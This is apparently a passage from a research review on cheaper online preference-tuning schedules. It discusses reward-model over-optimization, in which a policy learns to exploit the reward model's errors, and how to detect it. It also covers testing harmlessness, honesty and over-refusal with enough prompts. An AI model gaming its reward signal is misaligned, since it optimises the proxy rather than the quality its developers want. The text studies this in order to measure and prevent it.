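Online DPO normally has neither of these protections. It continues training from the latest policy, and both Lanchantin and colleagues and Noukhovitch and colleagues kept the reward model fixed throughout their runs. Wolf and colleagues' results may still exaggerate the danger for such runs, because they used very small models and a very weak penalty on drift, and each of their rounds was a long training run.

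### Whether cheaper schedules make it worse

A more efficient schedule could worsen over-optimization, so that the policy never becomes as good as it would with standard training. Or it could bring the policy to the same peak quality sooner, in which case the developer only has to stop training earlier.

In Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs, training on older responses slowed learning but did not raise the KL divergence at a given win rate. Asynchronous training and faster sampling allow more updates per hour, so a policy may reach its peak in less time but after about the same number of updates.

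Extra updates on each response and extra responses per prompt are riskier, since both led to a higher KL divergence at the same win rate. For extra responses, this may be because choosing the highest-scoring response also favors those the reward model overrates. If the true quality of responses and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the higher-scoring of two responses is on average 0.40 above average in true quality and overrated by the same amount. For the highest-scoring of four, both figures rise to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from each pair, but it also learns more of the reward model's errors. Methods that favor pairs with a large gap in score may have the same effect.

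Over-optimization can also lead to very different policies with the same win rate. Suppose a policy's true win rate climbs to 62% after 600 updates and then declines. One run might stop at 57% on the way up and another at 57% on the way down. The second policy will have drifted further from the supervised model, and more training would make it worse. A developer can tell the two apart by recording the KL divergence from the supervised model and the win rate several times during training, using a judge independent of the reward model to measure the win rate.

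### Tests of harmlessness and honesty

Direct tests of harmlessness or honesty after cheaper tuning are hard to find. *Random Is Hard to Beat* comes closest, with experiments on harmlessness prompts, but it relied entirely on automatic judges. GPT-5-mini was told to pick a single winner based on helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy, completeness, clarity and appropriateness, so a response could win for being clearer or more complete despite being less safe. For general prompts, honesty about limitations and uncertainty was likewise one of several criteria for a single choice. Neither result shows whether the model became more harmful or less honest.

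Ordinary chat tests are unlikely to reveal such changes. Suppose 10 of 500 test prompts are dangerous requests. If a model from standard training refuses all ten and a model from cheaper training complies with five, the win rate falls by at most one point, which is well within the uncertainty of the published comparisons.

A separate test on dangerous requests would be far more sensitive, but detecting rare failures would still take many prompts. If a model complies with none of 500 dangerous requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Detecting an increase from 0.5% to 1% with 80% probability would take about 4,700 prompts per model. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that returns only empty responses would pass a test of dangerous requests alone.
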